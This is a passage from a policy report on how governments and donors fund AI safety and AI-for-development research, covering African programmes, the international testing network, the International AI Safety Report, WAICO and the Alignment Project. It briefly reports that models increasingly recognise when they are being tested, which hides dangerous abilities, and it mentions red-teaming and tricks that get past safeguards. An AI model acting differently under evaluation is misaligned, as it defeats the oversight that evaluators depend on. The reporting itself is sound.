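Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, started its AI for Development programme in 2020 with Sweden's aid agency. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* puts the budget of the first phase, in Africa, at 20 million Canadian dollars. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) became the partner for a much larger second phase in 2024. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025) says this phase runs to March 2029 and that FCDO is providing £53 million of its £63.6 million budget.

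By April 2025 the programme had 12 university laboratories set up or planned in 11 African countries, along with three centres for policy research and several networks for testing new uses of AI. Researchers in Ghana trained a model to identify mosquito species by the sound of their wings. A Kenyan team built software that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language, and another made a chatbot that answers young people's questions about HIV in local slang. Grantees also helped draft the AI strategies of six African governments and the African Union.

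FCDO judges the programme by indicators such as the number of new AI tools for health (57, against a target of 47), the number of people who use them, and whether countries rise in an index of responsible AI. The programme also supported 19 graduate students in its first year. None of the indicators measures research on the dangers of the most advanced models.

Both governments sincerely describe the programme's aim as "safe" and "responsible" AI. The dangers IDRC lists, however, are bias, inequality, lost jobs and government surveillance. Policy research on these real harms overlaps with AI safety in the broad sense, but work on a mosquito classifier does not, even if it is done responsibly.

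The word "evaluation" causes similar confusion. In October 2025, Britain, Canada and a private foundation launched the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which pays for experiments on whether AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. When Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates a model, however, it usually tries to find out what harm the model could do.

| Public funding | Who pays | Amount | Main purpose |
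|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development | Britain and Canada | £63.6 million, 2024–29 | Using AI in poorer countries, and policy |
| AI Evidence Alliance | Britain, Canada and a private foundation | £2.75 million | Finding out which AI tools work |
| Africa Compute Initiative | Canada's IDRC | 8.4 million Canadian dollars over three years | Computing power for African AI research of any kind |
| African safety hub | Britain and Canada | Not announced | Research and training on AI's harms |
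| Grant to AI Safety South Africa | Britain's AI Security Institute | $134,000 | Research on testing AI models |

The hub belongs to AI for Development, so the first row presumably includes its budget. Only the funding in the last two rows is clearly for research on risks.

### The African safety hub

The British government announced the hub on 1 October 2025 in *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the Global Center on AI Governance lead it together. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* calls it the first of the programme's African laboratories to specialise in policy and governance.

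The hub's idea of safety starts from harms that people in Africa already suffer. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* emphasises disinformation and faked images, especially those that target women and girls. The hub plans to develop tools that detect risks in several African languages, and to let communities report harms. It also plans work that would be familiar to researchers at an AI safety institute in London, including a university course in technical AI safety and workshops on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

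The planned scale is modest. The hub lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets targets of at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two. But unlike the private programmes, the hub offers a route to a degree at an African university.

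The public and private efforts also share people. Jonathan Shock, who directs the university's AI Initiative and helps lead the hub, was one of the academics behind the privately funded fellowship.

### Priorities, security rules and aid cuts

The simplest explanation for the balance of public spending is that governments care more about other things. The United Nations consultation before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first.

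This fits the British and Canadian programme well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. "Capacity-building" can mean training people to test dangerous models or to build chatbots, so a government could rank it first and still want more safety researchers. The people who send submissions to the United Nations are also not a random sample.

Security policy has a smaller and more specific effect. Canada forbids its public research funders to support researchers affiliated with certain foreign institutions, listed as Named Research Organizations. IDRC has to apply this rule, and FCDO noted in 2025 that the rule could limit grants in the Indo-Pacific, where the programme was about to expand. IDRC was counting how many researchers in the region had such affiliations, and FCDO kept its rating of the risk at moderate. FCDO mentioned no such difficulty in Africa, where the programme had done most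 of its work. Like the American conditions on research grants, the rule does not bind private donors.

In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid to pay for more defence spending. According to *UK aid spending to 2029*, by the official aid watchdog ICAI, aid will fall from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027–28, a drop of 42%. South Africa's allocation will fall to zero by 2028–29, and Kenya's to £5 million. Other donors are cutting too, and global aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest fall on record.

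These cuts may not affect the AI programme directly, because central departments can spend money in a country beyond that country's allocation. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, could not establish whether the programme is funded from the £70 million that FCDO has set aside for technology over three years. If it is, it would absorb roughly half of that money. Vota also points out that FCDO's new list of priorities includes humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature, but not digital technology.

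The cuts threaten the programme's future but cannot explain its choice of subjects. In 2024, before the government announced the cuts, British and Canadian officials designed the second phase around development. They added the safety hub eight months after the announcement. So the share of aid that went to safety rose while total aid fell, at least briefly.

The programme has continued after losing a partner before. FCDO replaced Sweden in the second phase, and grantees told reviewers that the direction hardly changed. Some laboratories have also received support from other governments, including the one in Ghana, which received €1.03 million from the French embassy. If Britain left, though, Canada would have to replace more than four-fifths of the current budget.

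### Visas, computers and supervisors

Even if a government or a donor wanted to spend much more, some obstacles would remain, such as the difficulty of travelling to Britain or the United States, where most of the fellowships are. The Cape Town organisers hoped to attract researchers who face restrictive visa rules, and the mixed nationalities of their fellows suggest some demand. But they published no figures on how many people had lost places elsewhere because they could not get a visa, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

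Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* aims to give African researchers more access. The Cape Town fellowship, however, budgeted only 2% of its costs for computing, about $410 a fellow, and also had donated computing time. Much safety research uses existing models and needs little computing. The shortage is more serious for researchers who want to train large models and study how their behaviour develops.

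The lack of supervisors seems to be a tighter limit. All the mentors the Cooperative AI Foundation named work at institutions outside Africa. The East African volunteers turned learners away because they had nobody to teach them. FCDO has the same concern on a larger scale, and warns that a sudden flow of money could overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to handle it. It suggests that stronger organisations could manage the funds at first while local ones build their finance departments.

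Supervisors take years to train, so donors cannot remove this obstacle quickly. They can pay people elsewhere to supervise remotely, as the Cape Town fellowship did, and hope that some of the fellows become mentors. The programmes were also short of money. The Cape Town organisers could at first afford only six fellows, although they had room for 15 and already had the mentors.

### Applying to an American funder

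Coefficient Giving accepts applications from anywhere in the world. Its call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, had no geographic restrictions, according to *Request for Proposals*, an AI-generated summary of the call on an effective altruism website. Individuals and organisations could apply, whether in universities, companies or non-profits. A charity outside the United States might face extra checks before it received a grant, as one would expect from American tax law.

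Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which took less than an hour, and most could expect a reply within three weeks. Grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. That is far more than the smaller African programmes need. The whole South African Condor camp cost about a third of the lower figure, and ILINA's shortfall was well under half of it. A small group could presumably ask for less, but the usual grant size suggests that the funder had larger organisations in mind.

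A separate programme for training and mentoring suits such groups better. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, another AI-generated summary on the same site, describes grants for full-time or part-time projects, with applications open all year and most decisions made within three months. The summary does not mention visas, so a successful applicant who needs to travel may still have trouble getting one.

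Foreign groups often avoid some of the paperwork by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money and passes it on. AI Safety South Africa raises donations through Ashgro Inc (donation page, *AI Safety South Africa*), and ILINA uses the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Fiscal sponsorship cost the Cape Town fellowship 8% of its budget, four times as much as computing.

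### Who chooses the subject?

Critics object that donors in rich countries decide what researchers in poorer ones should worry about. Two of the Cape Town organisers' stated aims were to "channel talent into research domains identified by" the Cooperative AI Foundation and to shape the African research agenda. They also hoped that the fellows' work would inform the direction of the publicly funded safety hub. Fellows could work on something else under a "wildcard" option, but only if a funder wanted to support it.

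One reply is that more than 1,000 people chose to apply, knowing what the subjects were. But $3,000 a month is attractive to a young researcher, who might have chosen a different subject for the same stipend. A better reply is that a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would affect Africa too, so Africans have reason to study it whoever first suggested the idea. That justifies offering the subject but does not show that it should come before the faked images and disinformation that the hub emphasises.

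The hub proposes that African institutions set the priorities, so that they help write international rules instead of responding to rules written by others. FCDO and IDRC support this, and local researchers lead the laboratories. But the two governments still decide what counts as success. They revise the targets together and chose to measure health tools and inclusion. Public money therefore changes the foreign donor's agenda but doesn't remove it. An African university that wanted complete freedom would need African money, and none of these programmes lists an African government among its funders.

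Having both kinds of donor in Cape Town may help a little, because a student there can now compare two quite different accounts of what is dangerous about AI, though neither donor set out to offer that comparison.

### Who leaves?

The other common objection is that the best people will emigrate once trained. None of these programmes has published figures on where its alumni live, so nobody can yet measure how many leave. The successes they advertise suggest the worry is reasonable. Condor's examples of alumni in AI safety positions include a research assistant at GovAI, a British institute. AI Safety South Africa's include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation in London. Either person could be working remotely, but a programme that counts such posts as its best results has little reason to discourage people from leaving.

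Some alumni have started projects in their home countries. Two Brazilian students wrote a handbook on how to study the inner workings of AI models and started a class on the subject at their university in Rio de Janeiro. Six South Africans founded university groups that later students can join if somebody keeps them going. The Cape Town organisers also reported growing demand for safety researchers at three South African universities, although they had an interest in saying so.

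How much emigration matters depends on what the donor wants. Condor's stated purpose is to reduce the risk from AI by finding talented people in the Global South. A Brazilian who does excellent safety research in London serves that purpose as well as one who stays in Rio, perhaps better if her colleagues there are stronger. FCDO and IDRC are trying to build up institutions in poorer countries, so for them her move would be at least partly a loss. A donor who also wants to build up local institutions should probably pay for lectureships and doctoral places as well as short fellowships, because people who finish a three-month programme need a reason to stay.

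## International research networks, public and private

Governments already pay for much cross-border AI safety work. Nine countries and the European Union test AI models together, Britain supplies most of the staff for an international review of the science, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel. China takes part in some of this work, and the United States has stayed out of some of it.

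### Testing models together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the government bodies that test advanced AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after its British and American members did the same. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

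China is not a member. It had no counterpart to the institutes until 2025, which could explain why it was absent at the start, but not why it is still absent.

By July 2025 the network had run three joint tests. The third was on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity, a subject that governments usually guard. This was collaboration in the strict sense, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists four Australian contributors, including a unit of the national science agency and a university institute.

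The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guide to good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guide. It advises outside organisations that test models to decide what a test is for before choosing the questions, to report settings and scoring so that others can compare results, and to keep good logs. It also covers elicitation, which means working to get the best performance out of a model. Otherwise, a model may look harmless only because the tester used it badly.

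The institutes do not want to share everything, even with allies. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's aims and methods, but should withhold test questions about weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, as well as the details of tricks that get past a model's safeguards.

The United States still contributes to the network. Its standards agency, NIST, published the network's earlier list of agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the new guide builds on NIST's own guidance. So American officials do some joint work with foreign testers, although joint research is not on their centre's list of tasks. Despite its membership, Britain's institute was subject to the American block on early access to new models until October 2026.

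Each government presumably pays for its own institute's work. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed joint funding for a secretariat and for members with fewer resources. Britain has since become the network's coordinator and does some of what a secretariat would do. Poorer members may still need help. Kenya is not on the Australian department's list of participants at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, though it may have stayed away for reasons other than money.

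If one member left, the others would lose its testers but could carry on. Britain's departure would be more disruptive, because they would also need a new coordinator.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at the British AI summit of 2023 asked for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, reviewing what the systems can do, what harm they might cause and how developers could prevent it. They found that testing models before release had become harder because models now more often recognise when they are being tested. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

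The British government pays for much of the administration, and the Crown owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the other five work for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec where Bengio is also based. The writers come from universities and from non-profits such as Epoch AI and the Carnegie Endowment, so private donors may well have paid for some of their time.

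An advisory panel of government nominees comments on the drafts. The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated someone, as well as the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The list includes China but not the United States. It may be incomplete, since the word "including" introduces it, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice from July 2025, describes a panel of nominees from 30 nations, only one more than the 2026 edition names. The United States therefore probably did not nominate anyone this time, although it contributed to the interim version in 2024.

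That would be a striking change, because nominating an adviser commits a government to very little. The advisers gave only technical feedback, the writers had full control of the text, and the report recommends no policies. It also draws on existing research, so a government can take part without revealing secrets.

American scientists took part anyway. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Stanford helped write the report, and Stuart Russell was a senior adviser, as were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. All three, like Bengio, had convened the privately funded scientists' dialogues. One of the writers works for Concordia AI in Beijing. Scientists can evidently take part when their government doesn't, at least if another government pays for the secretariat.

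Britain could end that arrangement fairly easily. Mila's staff might keep the review going, but somebody would have to replace nine people and persuade 29 governments that the new sponsor was as suitable as Britain.

### Singapore and the United Nations

Singapore has used public money to bring Chinese and Western scientists together on AI safety research. In 2025 its government hosted a conference where scientists agreed on a set of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The Consensus divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. Singapore's AI safety institute published the 2026 edition, which Chinese and Western scientists steered together.

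Few governments are as well placed as Singapore's to coordinate research priorities across borders. Singapore and the United States both belong to the institutes' network, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who represented Singapore at the network's Vancouver meeting, had also signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing. But a list of priorities only coordinates research, and no country is obliged to fund the work on it.

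The United Nations has the widest membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call. They serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In a preliminary report released about a week before the July 2026 Global Dialogue in Geneva, the panel warned that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing abilities, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

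ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, ran the dialogue together with UNESCO and two UN offices, so member states presumably paid for most of it through their contributions. China has backed both the dialogue and the panel.

Safe and trustworthy AI is one of four themes the United Nations proposed for Geneva. The others are AI's opportunities and effects on society, gaps between rich and poor countries, and human rights. The panel's remit is also broad. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their own review to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN's work.

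The dialogue should continue even if one government loses interest, since the General Assembly established it by resolution and the second session will take place in New York in May 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions before the Geneva session included a request to continue the process. A powerful country can still weaken such talks by sending only working-level officials, as the United States did in Geneva.

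### China's own organisation

China is building a public network of its own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and open to all countries.

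WAICO's stated purpose is to help countries in the Global South develop AI faster and improve their ability to use and govern it. This is closer to the British and Canadian development programme in Africa than to the institutes' network. The Shanghai conference also discussed safety, and the chair's statement calls for AI to remain under human control, for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for prudence from leading companies. It also proposes emergency mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. But it assigns none of these tasks to WAICO and gives no budget for the organisation. China, as the host, will presumably pay a large share of the costs at first.

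For now, WAICO competes with the other networks mainly for the attention of poorer countries. That could change if it adopted another of the conference's proposals, that countries recognise one another's AI standards. WAICO's members might then accept one set of safety tests while the institutes' network promoted another, and a company wanting to sell everywhere would have to pass both.

### The Alignment Project

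Britain's Alignment Project combines public, corporate and philanthropic money. AISI lists 16 backers. The public ones include AISI itself, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also contribute, as do private funds such as Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is not on the list.

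OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does not break down the rest, so it is unclear whether most of the money is public. According to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and Canada's institute offered up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research. Some of this global fund's public money was therefore intended to stay in Canada.

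The government-led fund was already large for its field when it started in 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave less than that to technical alignment and oversight research the year before, about $12 million. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a news publication. The comparison slightly favours the government, because the £15 million included private contributions and Coefficient spent much more on AI safety as a whole.

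#### Who could apply

AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that researchers could be based in any country, subject to checks on their organisation and anti-money-laundering checks. A university qualified if its own country's main research agency could fund it, so under these rules a laboratory at Tsinghua could have applied.

The compulsory checks covered an organisation's legal registration and finances, and included a screening by Spotlight, a British government tool for vetting grant applicants. AISI would reject an applicant for financial instability, a risk of fraud or failure to meet the eligibility rules. It also reserved the right to make further checks, without specifying what they would cover. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the backers could also remove anyone whose information did not satisfy them. Concern about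 a university's links with a foreign army could easily come up at that stage, though the published grounds for rejection do not mention it.

A British university could also have applied with a Chinese collaborator. AISI allowed joint applications, paid only the host organisation, and made it responsible for the partners it chose. This left university administrators to judge the risk, and they have good reason to be cautious.

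More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. The 60 winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The projects that AISI describes in detail are led from Canada and the United States. Security checks might have excluded teams from some of the other countries, but so might the ordinary assessment of each team's expertise and track record, which tend to be strongest in countries that already have a lot of AI research.

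#### The terms of the money

Some conditions favour rich institutions without mentioning any country. The standard grant agreement from DSIT, the British science ministry that then housed AISI, requires recipients to spend their own money and claim it back each month. AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. A volunteer group in East Africa probably can't wait for reimbursement the way a large university can. AISI also recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund in general.

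The agreement allows the grant to end without anyone being at fault, with 30 working days' notice instead of the usual three months. An academic who had just hired an assistant might find a private donor's two-year commitment more reassuring.

AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project. American researchers had a further reason to check their contracts for such restrictions, because they could lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls if a sponsor had the right to block publication. The same clause might be only a minor inconvenience to a British researcher.

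#### Independence and the missing second round

Four of the backers develop or sell the kind of AI that the fund is supposed to make safer, and each funder could score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI justifies its contribution by saying that independent teams need to test different approaches. That is reasonable, but a team that hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses its sponsor. Government money reduces this problem because a team can hope for a grant from AISI instead.

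Bengio's position is awkward too. He advises the Alignment Project, and one of its first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest when judging applications, and LawZero might have won a grant anyway. But Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped found the scientists' dialogues, so four bodies with different sponsors depend a good deal on his judgement and reputation.

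When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. By August, AISI said on *The Alignment Project*'s website that applications were closed and a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason. Private foundations also sometimes drop planned funding without explanation.

AISI has also offered public money to foreign researchers without involving private partners. AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The institute's grant to AI Safety South Africa shows that such funding can reach researchers outside rich countries.

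### What private networks can do

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its second annual conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Two smaller networks do related work. FAR.AI, which organised the first of the scientists' dialogues, holds workshops for researchers who study how to keep AI under control. AI Safety Connect arranges meetings around official AI summits so that researchers can talk to the officials attending.

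No government runs these networks, but some of their funding may be public. IASEAI met in a building that belongs to a UN agency, and many of the researchers at such events have public salaries and travel budgets. FAR.AI has handled philanthropic money, including one of Jaan Tallinn's grants to the Safe AI Forum. Confirming that all three are philanthropically funded would require seeing their accounts.

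Private networks can admit people as individuals. A researcher whose country has no safety institute cannot join the institutes' network, but she can register for a conference. A Chinese scientist can attend a workshop without the American and Chinese governments first agreeing on whether China may join an official body. Organisers can also invite people whom their own governments would not nominate, including critics of those governments.

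Private networks can also define safety broadly. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* (2026) describes a session on human values and social norms at the IASEAI conference, where speakers presented indexes of how AI affects human rights and democratic values. Members of the institutes' network would probably be uncomfortable with an index that ranks their own respect for democracy.

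This freedom has drawbacks. A conference has no special right to examine an unreleased model, whereas AISI advertises priority access to leading ones. Nor can a conference show its participants secret intelligence about hackers or commit anyone to a common test. The number of countries represented is a poor measure of how much research people do together afterwards. Private organisers must still obey sanctions law, as NeurIPS discovered, and their guests still need visas.

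### Do the public networks stop at allies?

Only some of them do. The two rivals' positions differ from one network to the next.

| Network | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes' network | Member | Not a member |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Not listed among the nominating countries, though Americans helped write it | Nominated an adviser |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | A US-based scientist on the steering committee | Five members of the steering committee |
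| UN Global Dialogue | Took part at working level | Has a seat and backs the dialogue |
| WAICO | Free to join | Founder and host |
| Alignment Project | Researchers have won grants | No rule against applying |

Governments fund contact between Western and Chinese scientists to review published research or agree on priorities, but publicly funded joint testing of models has mostly stayed among friendly governments. This fits the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who considered shared protocols the safest kind of joint work and evaluations riskier.

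Secrecy explains only part of the pattern. Much of what the institutes' network produces is published advice on choosing test questions and keeping logs. Chinese testers could help write such advice without seeing dangerous prompts, and the network could exclude them from the cybersecurity exercises. The members seem to have either made a political choice about whom to work with or never revisited the list of countries that met in Seoul in 2024.

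The same choice limits what private organisers can achieve. They can bring Chinese and British testers to the same workshop, but the testers cannot bring models or test data that belong to their governments or to companies. A joint test would need permission from both governments. If the two governments compare good practice in testing, as Scott Bessent expects, the network's guide would be a convenient starting point, because it already builds on American guidance and the Chinese side can read it without joining the network.
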